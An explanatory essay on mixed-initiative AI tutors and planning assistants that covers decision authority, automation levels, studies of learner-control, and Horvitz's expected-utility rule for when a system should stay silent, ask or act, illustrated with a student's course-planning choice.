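# Mixed-initiative AI that supplies evidence while learners decide

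## What mixed initiative and decision authority mean

In mixed-initiative interaction, a person and a computer system work together, and either may start a step, ask a question or propose an action. The idea comes from research on computer tutors around 1970, and designers have since applied it to assistants that help people plan train routes, calendars and working days. Initiative means taking the next step in a conversation or task. Decision authority is the separate right to settle the matter, which includes choosing among the options and vetoing or overriding another party's choice. For example, a planning assistant takes the initiative when it looks up failure rates unasked, but the student keeps decision authority if she then picks her own courses.

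Suppose Lena, a second-year student, plans to take a statistics course next term. Her planning assistant finds that 30% of earlier students with similar records failed it, and suggests that she postpone. Lena decides among three options. She can stay in the course and risk failing, which could mean repeating it and waiting to start courses that build on it. She can postpone, which will certainly lose her time, may delay her graduation, and still leaves her with a statistics course to pass. Or she can take it now with support, such as weekly tutoring, which would leave fewer hours for other courses or a job. The 30% figure alone does not show how students fared if they waited or had tutoring, so it does not show which option is best.

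### From a geography tutor to a calendar assistant

The teaching programs of the 1960s mostly drilled students by asking them questions. *AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970), whose title refers to computer-assisted instruction, presented an alternative called SCHOLAR. The program stored its facts, at first about the geography of South America, in a semantic network, a web of linked concepts from which it composed both questions and answers. The student could interrupt at any time with a question or request, as Carbonell and Collins (1974) explain, so nobody had to script the dialogue in advance. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* (1984) gives the definition of mixed initiative that grew out of this work, which is that either party can ask questions and expect reasonable responses from the other. It contrasts this with MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections,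 whose users could not volunteer information or direct the program's reasoning.

A transcript in Collins (1974), *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction*, shows a high-school student using the freedom to ask questions to find an answer. SCHOLAR asked for the capital of Chile. The student asked for some cities in Chile, received a list that began with Santiago, and then answered "Santiago". SCHOLAR still controlled the lesson. It ranked topics by importance tags in its network, allotted time to each, and moved on when the time ran out.

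Collins also tested this style of teaching in three experiments, each with eight high-school students. He compared a tutorial mode with one that presented a block of facts and then quizzed the student on them. Students learned significantly more from the tutorial mode in the first two experiments, the two in which they could ask questions. But Collins attributed most of the gain to a second, deeper pass over the material, and only a small part to the questions. These were small experiments on geography facts, which are very different from course planning, but they are a reason not to assume that students learn more simply because they are free to take the initiative.

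James Allen's group at the University of Rochester extended the idea from tutoring to planning. *Planning in Complex Worlds via Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Allen, Schubert and Ferguson, 1997) described TRAINS-95, a system that helped a human manager route railway engines between cities. The group argued that people know the high-level goals and have principles that are hard to quantify, while computers are good at keeping track of detail. The map was so simple that a perfect route planner would have been easy to build, but the group deliberately weakened theirs so that it planned only short stretches and picked its paths at random. They did this because they doubted that anyone could build a perfect planner for a realistic problem, and they wanted the manager to have to work with the system.

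Allen and colleagues model joint planning as a loop. The parties settle on a goal, gather constraints and preferences, produce a solution as soon as they can, and then criticise, correct or accept it. Criticism sends them back to gathering constraints. The researchers informally analysed an hour of two people solving such problems together. Evaluating and comparing options made up 25% of the interaction, suggesting courses of action 23%, and establishing the state of the world 13%. One hour of talk is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that a good planning partner devotes much of its effort to what bears on a choice. The researchers expected the share of comparison to rise once a computer did the analysis.

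Meanwhile, interface researchers were arguing over how much a computer should do unasked. Ben Shneiderman wanted people to operate interfaces directly, so that they would feel in control and remain responsible for the outcome. Pattie Maes thought growing complexity made delegation to software agents inevitable. Abbas, Wohn and colleagues recount the dispute in *Having Lunch Now* (2026). In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches, using LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook mail program, as his test case. When a user opened a message that seemed to be about a meeting, LookOut weighed the likely benefits and drawbacks of acting, then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a calendar entry without asking. If it could not work out the day of the meeting, it displayed the whole week. The user could edit the entry and had to save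 it.

That last step matters more here than the guessing before it. Horvitz's twelve principles cover such things as the user's uncertain goals, the timing of help, and easy ways to dismiss or refine it, but none is devoted to who has the last word. Marti Hearst's definition that year, in her introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, doesn't single this out either. In her definition, each agent, human or computer, contributes what it is best suited to contribute at the most appropriate time. The save button settles the question of authority well enough for a calendar entry, but a degree plan needs an explicit answer.

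### Leading the conversation, leading the task, and deciding

"Initiative" has never had one agreed meaning. Jiang and Arkin (2015) list several from earlier work, including controlling the flow of conversation, exercising a power to perform a task, and taking over the conversation by presenting a goal. The second is close to authority, which is why initiative and authority get confused.

Chu-Carroll and Brown's *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997) draws the most useful distinction, between dialogue initiative and task initiative, and illustrates it with an example from course planning. A student wants to take a class in natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. The adviser can simply name the teacher. Or she can object that the student lacks the prerequisite, a course in artificial intelligence. Or she can object and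 also recommend that the student take distributed programming instead and audit the language class. If she only objects, she takes the dialogue initiative, because she steers the conversation to establish whether the plan is valid. When she adds the alternative, she takes the task initiative too, because she is now proposing what to do.

To see how often one party leads the conversation while the other leads the task, Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of dialogue in which a manager planned rail shipments with a partner playing the system. The system led the conversation in about 30% of turns and the task in about 4%. Three coders agreed tolerably on who led the conversation, but their agreement on who led the task (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect) was below 0.67, the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown attribute the low kappa partly to how rarely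 the system led the task, which makes kappa hard to interpret. They also warn that these dialogues are not typical of collaboration in general.

Their analysis of cues applies to Lena. If she asks how many students fail statistics, she wants a fact and keeps the lead in both the conversation and the task. If she asks whether her plan is sensible, she invites the assistant to lead the conversation for a while. If she asks "Any suggestions?", she lets it lead the task as well. She still makes the decision herself in all three cases.

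Decision authority is thus separate from both kinds of initiative, and it cannot be determined from a record of who spoke first. Even an adviser who holds both kinds of initiative cannot make the student take distributed programming. She may also be unable to waive the prerequisite if that rule belongs to the department, in which case somebody outside the conversation holds part of the authority.

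A system can start every conversation and still leave the decisions to the person. Abbas and colleagues gave 12 graduate students a planning coach called PITCH, built on a large language model, for two weeks. PITCH started a conversation each morning about the day's plan and another each evening about how the day had gone, 336 in all. The students accepted some suggestions, negotiated others, corrected the agent's assumptions, and at times resisted or stopped engaging. They still decided how to spend their days. But PITCH could lead a conversation badly, and the researchers describe breakdowns caused by its rigidity and by its taking a turn too early.

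The reverse happens when someone types every prompt to a chatbot but lets it make the choices. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (Fan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Jelson and colleagues in which many students delegated most of an essay to AI, from exploring the topic to revising the text, and some delegated all of it. Such a student starts each exchange and formally decides, since she could reject any paragraph. But real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, has largely passed to the program. In a cruder version, Lena could question a registration system for as long as she liked, but it would assign her courses by a rule she could not override.

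### Evidence, recommendation, proposal and automatic action

An assistant that has found the 30% figure can do four different things with it.

| Contribution | What the assistant might tell Lena | If Lena does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Of earlier students with records like yours, 30% failed this course." | Her plan stays as it is |
| Recommendation | "I think you should postpone statistics." | Her plan stays as it is |
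| Proposal | "Here is your plan with statistics moved to next year; press accept to adopt it." | Her plan stays as it is |
| Automatic action | "I have moved statistics to next year." | Her plan has changed |

Evidence is information relevant to the choice that doesn't include a recommendation. A recommendation names the option the system favours. A proposal is a specific change that takes effect if the person with authority accepts it. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, an assistant that volunteers evidence leads the conversation, and one that recommends or proposes also leads the task. Only the automatic action changes Lena's plan without her agreement. An undo button would let her reverse it, but she would have to notice the change and act. If she had told the assistant to make such changes by itself, the action would rest on her authority, but she would have decided before seeing this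 particular case.

Ferguson and Allen (2005), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, define a proposal as something the speaker wants and will commit to if the other party does too. A speaker who is only reporting something isn't asking for that agreement, but the same sentence can serve either purpose. When a user says that she wants to purchase a projector for her class, she may be reporting a wish, to which "OK" is a fair reply. She may also be announcing something she will do herself, to which the system could reply "Good luck with that", or proposing a joint goal. Because their system is meant to be an assistant, it treats the statement as a proposal where possible, then checks whether the goal makes sense before committing to it.

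That seems a sensible default for a projector. It is riskier for Lena, who might type "I want to drop statistics" at the end of a bad afternoon. An assistant that took this as a proposal, agreed, and changed her registration would be treating a mood as a decision.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, in this case Lena's expectation that the assistant will serve her well where she cannot easily check it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what she does with its output. They often go together, but Lena may distrust the assistant and still postpone the course because registration closes tonight, or think highly of it and stay in the course because she has already arranged tutoring. Researchers can therefore measure her trust with a survey question about confidence, but they can see her reliance only in her choices.

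Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lena's result alone cannot show whether the system was right. Suppose she rejects its recommendation to postpone and passes. Most comparable students passed too, so her pass does not prove the advice was bad, and a fail would not have proved it good. The advice should be judged by whether postponing was the better choice for her given what anyone could know at the time. To check that, an evaluator needs outcomes for many students who chose differently. If the system gives only evidence, Lena has no advice to follow, but she can still over-rely on it by accepting a figure that is wrong or does not apply to her.

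Learners may still rely too much on a system that is open about its uncertainty. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which students working with a social robot caught flawed arguments more often when the robot expressed uncertainty, but still trusted its solution too much.

### Why learners are a special case

Learners are often novices both in the subject and in making decisions about it. The physician who consulted MYCIN already knew medicine, but Lena does not know statistics and may never have had to weigh a failure rate against a delayed degree. Novices also often don't know which question would help, unlike the student who asked SCHOLAR for Chilean cities.

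Information that is useful to an expert can also be inadequate for a learner. When William Clancey built a tutor called GUIDON on top of MYCIN's rules, he and his colleagues found that the rules linked findings to conclusions without the causal steps between them. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction* describes the result for students as an incomplete and easily forgotten model of the disease process. A failure rate also leaves out the causes, so Lena can act on it without learning why people fail the course or whether the reason applies to her.

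Learners may also need to learn how to decide. Educational researchers use the term self-regulated learning for students planning, monitoring and evaluating their own work. A student who hands those steps to an assistant loses the practice. Fan and colleagues define learner agency as a learner's capacity to act intentionally and make choices that fit her goals, and they treat it as largely a matter of how decision authority is divided between her and the AI. To have agency, she must be able to reject a recommendation and see the system adjust. Fan and colleagues also cite research in which learners struggled both to choose what to delegate and to keep to the limits they had set themselves.

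Help with deciding can get in the way of learning to decide. Fan and colleagues ran a design workshop in which 18 students used ChatGPT together with ChatWise, a second AI system that commented on how they were using the first. One tension they identified was between stepping in at once and leaving students room to regulate themselves. A tool that determines when and how a student should reflect has taken over some of the self-regulation it was meant to protect. So a designer has two goals for Lena: a good choice about statistics this term and a greater ability to make such choices by her final year. An assistant that led her to the right choice every time might do nothing to improve that ability.

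## Assigning each decision to the learner, the teacher, the institution or the system

Lena's course plan involves many decisions, and she doesn't need to make all of them. They include which earlier students count as comparable to her, whether she meets the prerequisites, how many tutoring places the university pays for, and which practice problem she works on tonight. A designer has to settle who makes each decision, rather than whether the student or the AI controls the whole plan.

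### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers started with a single scale of ten levels of automation, which Sheridan and Verplank set out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. In a later wording by Sheridan and two colleagues, the computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always (7), on request (8), or only when its own rules call for it (9). At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Lena's assistant is at level 4 if it recommends postponing the course, level 5 if it proposes this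 with an accept button, and level 7 if it moves the course and tells her afterwards.

The scale concerns choosing and acting, so it doesn't describe well an assistant that only finds the 30% figure. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). They argued that a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They were wary of heavily automating the choice where mistakes have serious consequences, and they included loss of skill among the effects a designer should check for.

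In these terms, a system in which the AI supplies evidence and the learner decides has high automation of gathering and analysis, and low automation of choosing and acting. Lena's assistant searches old student records and works out a failure rate, which she could not do herself, and she then picks an option and registers for it. Acting is the least sensitive of the four stages, since an assistant that fills in the registration form after she has chosen only saves her some typing. Analysis is more sensitive than it looks, because the assistant decides which students resemble Lena before she sees "30%", and another comparison might have given 15% or 40%.

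### The Agency Allocation Framework

These models describe one operator and one machine, but Lena's plan also involves an adviser, a department with rules and a university with a budget. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026) offers a method for such cases, the Agency Allocation Framework, which defines agency as "the locus of decision-making authority over learning-relevant decisions". Applying it means finding out who can initiate, choose, veto or override each decision.

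This definition is narrower than the usual sense of learner agency, which is a capacity rather than a form of authority. Lena could have full authority over a choice without being in a position to make it well. The narrow definition is useful because an outsider can check whether it is met. It also separates agency from engagement, since a student can work diligently all evening in a program that picks every task for her.

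In the first of the framework's five steps, the designer specifies the decision. "Which of the three options does Lena register for by the deadline?" is a better specification than "Should Lena postpone?", which leaves out tutoring.

The second step is to identify everyone who takes part and what each of them may do. A veto blocks a choice, while an override replaces it with another. One reasonable allocation for Lena would be this:

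| Decision | May initiate | Chooses | May veto | May override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take statistics now, take it with tutoring, or postpone | Lena, her adviser, the assistant | Lena | The department, if she lacks a prerequisite | Nobody overrides Lena |
| Waive a prerequisite | Lena, her adviser | The department | Nobody | An appeals board overrides the department |
| Which earlier students to compare her with | Lena, the assistant | The assistant, by a method the university sets | Lena, who can reject a comparison | The university overrides the assistant |
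| Which practice problem comes next | Lena, the tutoring program | Lena, from a few that the program selects | Her teacher | Her teacher overrides the program |

A designer is most likely to forget the comparison group, because it looks like a technical setting, yet the 30% figure depends on it.

In the third step, the designer describes the choice architecture, meaning the defaults, order, timing and effort that surround the options. Lena may have three options, but if postponing takes one click and tutoring takes three forms, the design favours postponing. Small cues can also steer choices. *The Effect of Informing Agency in Self-Directed Online Learning Environments* (Xie, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) recounts how players of a mathematics game could take its mini-games in any order but tended to follow a dotted line that joined them more or less arbitrarily. They learned no more than players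 who had little choice.

The fourth step is to state what counts as evidence about the decision, what stays unobserved, and who answers for errors. Registration records would show that Lena postponed, but not whether she felt free to refuse. The last step is to set the period for judging the outcome. Postponing may look good in December, when she has no failed course, and bad two years later if it has delayed her degree. Over an even longer period, an evaluator would want to know whether she has become better at planning without the assistant.

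Borchers and colleagues propose the framework but give no evidence yet that designers who use it build better systems. They apply it to one small decision, what a student does when she gets stuck on a problem in a tutoring program, and leave course recommendation to future work. For now, its main use is to make designers write down who makes each decision, which would otherwise stay implicit in the software.

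### Grounds for assigning a decision

The framework helps a designer describe an allocation but doesn't determine which allocation is right. Five considerations seem to matter most, and they sometimes conflict.

A high-stakes decision needs more care, but the stakes alone do not determine who should make it. Lena bears the fees, the delay and the risk of failing, and she knows best how much each matters to her. These are reasons to let her choose and to have her talk to an adviser first. They are weak grounds for letting the system choose, because its target may differ from hers. Borchers and colleagues warn that systems built to maximise predicted success may steer some learners towards "safer" paths and away from advanced material that they would have valued. When little is at stake, the system can choose and save everyone the effort.

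How easily a decision can be reversed is a separate factor in who should make it. A badly chosen practice problem wastes ten minutes, so a learner can choose freely and find out whether it helps. Dropping a course after the deadline may set the learner back a year. Designers can often make a decision easier to reverse, for instance by persuading the university to hold Lena's place for a week after she postpones.

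The usual argument for taking decisions away from learners is that they lack competence. Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2009), in *Combining shared control with variability over surface features*, argue that learners with too little knowledge should not make instructional choices without training or support, because they may select what they like rather than what they need. But a learner's competence varies by decision. Lena can't judge which statistics exercise prepares her for which later topic, though she knows best whether she can spare five hours a week for tutoring.

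Even when a learner has the knowledge, the formal right to choose may not be enough. Viberg, Poquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for people who oversee AI systems: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A tired student ten minutes before registration closes may meet only the first condition.

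Some choices also affect other people. Lena's choice of partners for a group project affects those partners, and if tutoring places are scarce, giving her one leaves one fewer for other students. A teacher or the institution needs at least some authority over such decisions, because Lena doesn't answer to the other students. The law also limits who can make some decisions.

Finally, making the choice may be part of what the learner should learn. A statistics tutor can select the exercises without taking away anything the course was meant to teach, but planning a degree is different because graduates will have to make similar plans without help. This can conflict with the argument from competence, since the students who make the worst choices may need the most practice. A sensible compromise is to let them practise on decisions they can reverse and have an adviser help with the others. Some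 tutoring programs go further and override a student's choice of task.

### What learner control did in experiments

Xie and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that varied both learners' control and the information they received. They built three versions of a website that teaches introductory Python and randomly assigned 79 novice programmers, mostly college students, to use one of them for a week. Two versions let learners choose any lesson or exercise from a map of concepts, and one of these also gave recommendations and estimates of how well the learner had mastered each concept. In the third version, the system picked each new exercise, though learners could still read the related lesson or go back over earlier material.

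| Version | Learners | Median exercises completed (of 43) | Median test score (of 39.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, with recommendations | 25 | 43 | 23.5 |
| Free choice, without recommendations | 23 | 43 | 23.0 |
| System picks | 31 | 29 | 21.8 |

Learners with free choice completed significantly more exercises, which Xie and colleagues interpret as a sign that they may have been more motivated. Test scores did not differ significantly. An earlier programming course and higher initial confidence both predicted a higher score, but the version of the website did not. Participants' comments suggest that deciding was a burden. One low scorer with free choice got lost several times and would have preferred the website to give her the next lesson.

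This result is tentative, partly because the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect on learning. The recommendations were sometimes poor, and two of the strongest learners tried them and gave up because the exercises were too advanced. Only learners with free choice saw the map. Several people in the other group complained that they could not tell how much remained, so the map may have kept learners going as much as free choice did. If so, Lena's assistant could easily offer a similar benefit by giving her a clear overview of her remaining courses, whoever makes the choices.

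Other researchers have split a single choice between the program and the learner. In *Selecting Learning Tasks* (2008), Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer had 55 health sciences students work through tasks under one of four arrangements, which varied in two ways. The program either selected each task itself or selected a few, from which the student picked one. It also either adapted the difficulty and support to the student's competence and reported mental load, or did not. Adaptation made learning more efficient, with better outcomes for less effort spent on the tasks. Both adaptation and shared choice raised "task involvement", a measure that combines learning outcomes with the effort put directly into learning.

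A year later the same team tested what the short list should contain. Ninety-four first-year students at a Dutch vocational school each completed twelve genetics tasks, with either the system or the student making the final selection. The tasks on offer had surface features, such as the species or the trait, that were either similar to those of earlier tasks or different. When they were different, shared control led to more involvement and better performance, both in training and on new problems. Corbalan and colleagues had expected this, because they thought learners who see no real difference between options do not feel in control.

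Both experiments compared shared control with control by the program. Neither included a group with complete freedom, so they cannot show that a short list works better than a long one. The findings are consistent with the earlier research summarized in *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026). When students choose freely, some stick to familiar tasks and others work on their weaknesses. Control alone rarely improves their results, and without support it can make them worse.

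Corbalan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cordova and Lepper in which learners who could make choices irrelevant to the lesson, such as naming the characters in an arithmetic game, scored significantly higher on a later test than learners with no control. If such trivial choices can raise scores, then better scores cannot show that decisions have been assigned to the right party. A university could choose all of Lena's courses, let her pick her assistant's name and colours, and perhaps still see her motivation rise.

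### How much control learners and teachers want

*How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires* (Borchers, Ooge and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with six middle-school students who tried mock-ups of an algebra practice app. Depending on the mock-up, the program chose the problems, the student chose a skill and the program found a matching problem, or the student chose the problem. The 2026 framework paper, which Borchers also led, cites these interviews as evidence that learners often do not want much choice.

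The interviews support a weaker claim. The students strongly preferred designs that gave them control, so that they could pick easier work when tired or practise for an upcoming test. But three liked recommendations because they would not always know what to select, and two saw that they might choose badly or need help with priorities. One of them thought the tutor should "force you to do something good" if a student kept picking sums like 1 + 1. The students were mostly content to choose the skill and let the program choose the problem. Six children reacting to mock-ups cannot settle much, but they are better described as wanting control over the larger choice and help with the smaller one than as not wanting much control.

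Larger surveys had similar results. In *Learner and Instructor Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Wu, Tang and Ericson (2025) offered 172 students on an introductory programming course four ways of deciding what type of help they would get.

| Who controls the type of help | Share of students |
|---|---|
| The learner alone | 23% |
| Mostly the learner, with suggestions from the system | 53% |
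| Mostly the system, though the learner can override it | 20% |
| The system alone | 4% |

The answers about the amount of help were similar. In earlier design sessions, six of ten instructors preferred to have the system mostly decide and let the learner override it, whereas eight of fifteen learners preferred to decide with suggestions. The instructors worried about overloading students with decisions, but three of them doubted that the system would represent a student accurately and concluded that the student should have the final say.

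In *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2026) showed 16 German secondary-school students storyboards in which either a student or an AI had full control over one kind of decision. Each story had a good and a bad ending. The students wanted to decide who saw their learning data, which one student described as "what I am". They were more willing to let a teacher or an AI assign their work, because they expected many classmates to choose easy tasks. They thought an AI could help organise group work but would not understand how classmates get on with each other. They wanted teachers to have the final say over the AI's recommendations. Because these preferences varied with the decision, a single setting for "more control" or "less control" would not have suited them. However, the students were reacting to imagined classrooms, and students with little experience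 of such systems may change their minds.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, surveyed 50 educators and 90 students about AI coding assistants. 62% of educators favoured indirect help such as hints, while 68% of students favoured direct answers. But both groups most often wanted the instructor to set a maximum level of help and the student to choose freely below it. Very few in either group wanted the system to control everything.

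All of this research concerns preferences, which are a weak guide to what helps people learn. Preferences matter more for deciding who should have authority, because a student who thinks a decision is rightfully hers may work around a system that takes it from her, even if the system chooses well.

### Choice, agency and overload

The psychologist Garvin Brod argues in *Agency Does Not Equal Choice* (2026) that offering learners more options does not necessarily support their agency. Drawing on his work, Borchers and colleagues describe agency as a capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence outcomes. A long list of options supplies at most one part of this. If Lena picks at random from forty electives that she can't tell apart, she has plenty of choice but exercises little agency. She exercises more when she tells her adviser that she wants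 to work in public health, asks which statistics course she needs and takes the one he names, because she is acting on a goal of her own even though she has almost no choice of course.

There is still a good case for giving learners a wide choice. Viberg and colleagues warn that learning analytics, software that tracks and reports on students' learning, often guides students towards behaviour that someone has already defined as optimal. They recommend letting learners choose which data to view, how feedback appears, and which of several courses of action to take. The worry is that whoever shortens the list of options builds their own idea of a good outcome into it. Lena may have a reason to take statistics now, such as a summer job that requires it, that no designer foresaw.

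Much of the disagreement is about who shortens the list of options and whether the learner can see the options left out. Viberg also co-authored the framework paper, which proposes "bounded agency" as an answer to overload. Bounded agency keeps most of the structure that makes a large system workable and creates a limited number of points where the learner has meaningful control and can learn to use it. Borchers and colleagues recommend options that learners can understand and that make a real difference, visible trade-offs, reversible decisions where possible, and support that builds the ability to choose.

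For Lena this could mean a screen that shows her three options, the likely weekly hours, months of delay and risk of failing for each, and a link to the full catalogue. The link lets her choose a plan that isn't on the assistant's short list. If the assistant drew up that list from predicted success alone, students with weak records would see only cautious plans, and without the link they might never learn that others existed.

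Bounded agency is a plausible way to address overload, and the results on shared control are consistent with it. But no one has yet tested it directly for a decision like Lena's. A direct test would compare students who see a short list with students who see every option, and follow both groups for years.

### Handing over control as competence grows

A boundary that suits a second-year student will probably be too tight by her final year. Corbalan and colleagues describe the "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps novices loses its value for experienced learners, who spend effort working out that they don't need it. One common remedy is to withdraw support in stages. Learners first study worked examples, then complete partial solutions, and finally solve whole problems alone.

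A planning assistant could treat decisions the same way. In her first year, Lena might see how an adviser weighed the options for a similar student. In her second, she would get the evidence and the three options, and compare the options herself. By her final year, she would draw up the options and say what evidence she wanted, and the assistant would look it up. The designer would automate less of the analysis each year, even though the software could do all of it from the start.

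In *Agency in Educational Technology*, Brod, Kucirkova and colleagues (2023) propose an "agency personalization loop", in which software automatically adjusts how much freedom each child gets, to balance letting the child choose content freely against assigning the content that suits the child best. They propose this because using agency well has prerequisites, which change as children develop.

It is hard to know when a learner is ready to decide. The system could start by asking her. One of Wu and colleagues' instructors suggested giving choices to students who want them and making the choices for students who don't. In their survey, students with more confidence in their computing ability wanted more control over the amount of help, though the correlation was weak (0.20 in size). Confidence also predicted test scores in the Python experiment, so it provides some useful information. But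 a system that relied on confidence alone would give overconfident students the most freedom and keep capable but timid students on a short list of options, where they would get less practice at choosing. Past decisions are better evidence. An adviser could look at whether Lena considered the alternatives, noticed what a figure left out, and revised her plan when her circumstances changed.

The table needs a separate row for who decides how much control a learner gets. If the assistant decides this alone, it has authority over every other row, even those assigned to Lena. It would be safer to let either Lena or the assistant suggest a change, and have Lena settle it with her adviser. She could also ask for more control at any time and would get a reason if the answer was no.

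## Deciding when the system should stay silent, ask or propose

Lena has the final say over her courses, but her assistant still has to decide when to bring them up. Suppose it finds the 30% figure on a Sunday night while she is writing an essay. Telling her at once will break her concentration, but if it waits for her to ask, she may register for statistics without ever seeing the figure. Horvitz's paper on LookOut, the calendar assistant, gives a rule for this choice. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimates it requires are hard to make. Later experiments give some idea of how much harm silence and interruption do.

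### The expected-utility rule

The rule starts from a guess about what the user wants. G is the goal the system could help with, and E is the evidence it has, such as the words in an email. Horvitz writes p(G|E) for the probability that the user has the goal given that evidence, or p for short. The system can act or stay silent, and the user either has the goal or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good the outcome is for the user:

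- u(act, G): the system acts, and the user wanted it to.
- u(act, not G): the system acts, and the user didn't want it to.
- u(silent, G): the system does nothing, though the user wanted help.
- u(silent, not G): the system does nothing, and the user wanted nothing.

The expected utility (EU) of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

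EU(silent) = p × u(silent, G) + (1 − p) × u(silent, not G)

The system should do whichever has the higher expected utility. Normally that means silence when p is low and action when p is high, with a threshold p* where the two are equal. To find p*, set the two expressions equal and collect the terms. Call u(act, G) − u(silent, G) the gain from wanted help, and u(silent, not G) − u(act, not G) the harm from unwanted help. At the threshold p × gain = (1 − p) × harm, so:

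p* = harm / (harm + gain)

If the harm equals the gain, the system should act once its confidence exceeds 50%. If the harm is three times the gain, the threshold rises to 75%.

Horvitz then adds the option of asking the user, which has one utility when she wants help and another when she doesn't. Asking is usually a little worse than acting when she wants help, because she has to answer a question first, but much better when she doesn't, because she can say no. This creates two thresholds, one between silence and asking and another between asking and acting. If questions are annoying enough, asking is never the best choice and only the original threshold between silence and acting remains.

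### Lena's case

Let G be "Lena wants help with her plan now". If the assistant acts, it rearranges her plan by itself, for instance by moving statistics to next year. If it asks, it poses a short question, such as "Do you want to go over next term's plan?" The utilities below are invented for illustration.

| | She wants help now | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1.0 |
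| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expected utilities are:

EU(act) = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

EU(silent) = 0.4p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

EU(ask) = 0.8p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8

Silence and asking are equal when 1 − 0.6p = 0.8, which gives p = 0.33. Asking and acting are equal when 0.2 + 0.7p = 0.8, which gives p = 0.86. The assistant therefore stays silent below 0.33, asks from 0.33 to 0.86, and acts above 0.86. If it couldn't ask, it would switch from silence to action at 0.62, so being able to ask lowers the threshold for speaking up and raises the threshold for acting.

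| What the assistant observes | p (assumed) | Silent | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena is writing an essay | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.27 | Silent |
| She has opened the registration page | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.62 | Ask |
| She types "Help me sort out next term" | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Act |

### What changes when the decision is Lena's

In the last row, Lena has asked for help, and the rule, applied unchanged, has the assistant move a course. But p is the probability that she wants help, not the probability that she wants to postpone statistics. Even if the assistant were certain that she wanted help, it would not have permission to postpone the course. For a consequential step like this one, the designer should remove "act" from the list of options, however confident the system is. The assistant then stays silent when p is below 0.33 and asks at every higher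 value.

With these utilities, the restriction lowers expected utility by at most 0.1, the difference between asking and acting when Lena certainly wants help. If the designer instead kept the option to act and lowered the score for unwanted action to 0, the bottom of Horvitz's scale, the assistant would still act whenever the probability that she wants help exceeded 0.89. The designer could also rate asking above acting even when Lena wants help, because she values being consulted. That would stop the assistant from acting, but her authority would depend on a number that somebody could later adjust.

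Besides asking questions, the assistant can still put a proposal on Lena's screen, such as a draft plan with statistics moved to next year. A proposal takes up her attention, so the designer can assign it utilities and let the rule determine when it appears. Lena still decides whether to move the course. The original rule can still govern minor steps, such as opening her plan when she seems to want it, because she can close the window.

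*Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) gives another reason not to let confidence unlock consequential actions: proactive systems estimate their uncertainty within a fixed picture of the task. Lena's assistant may be 95% sure that she wants help deciding which term to take statistics when she is wondering whether to leave the degree. If its model doesn't include that possibility, the 95% doesn't account for it. The paper draws on research about employees who act on their own initiative to argue that systems should take initiative where mistakes can be corrected. This argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, but it leads to the same restriction.

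### Where the probability and the utilities come from

LookOut estimated p with a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. A course-planning assistant would need other evidence, and students may not want it to use everything it could collect. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 330 secondary-school students in China what an AI mathematics tutor could use to work out when they needed help. Of these students, 74.5% would share their problem-solving steps, 73.0% their frequent types of mistake, 55.2% how long they had been stuck, and only 34.8% whether they were paying attention. A system that respects those limits will sometimes estimate p less accurately. For Lena, the open registration page is probably enough evidence without eye tracking.

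Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz stressed that the right values depend on the situation. Unwanted action does more harm when someone is deep in another task, and silence does more harm when someone who wants help is in a hurry. If an unwelcome question during Lena's essay is worth 0.5 instead of 0.8, the assistant should ask only when the probability that she wants help is above 0.56. On the last evening of registration, leaving her without help she wants might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the assistant should ask once that probability reaches 0.22. LookOut also delayed its offers after long emails, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read them.

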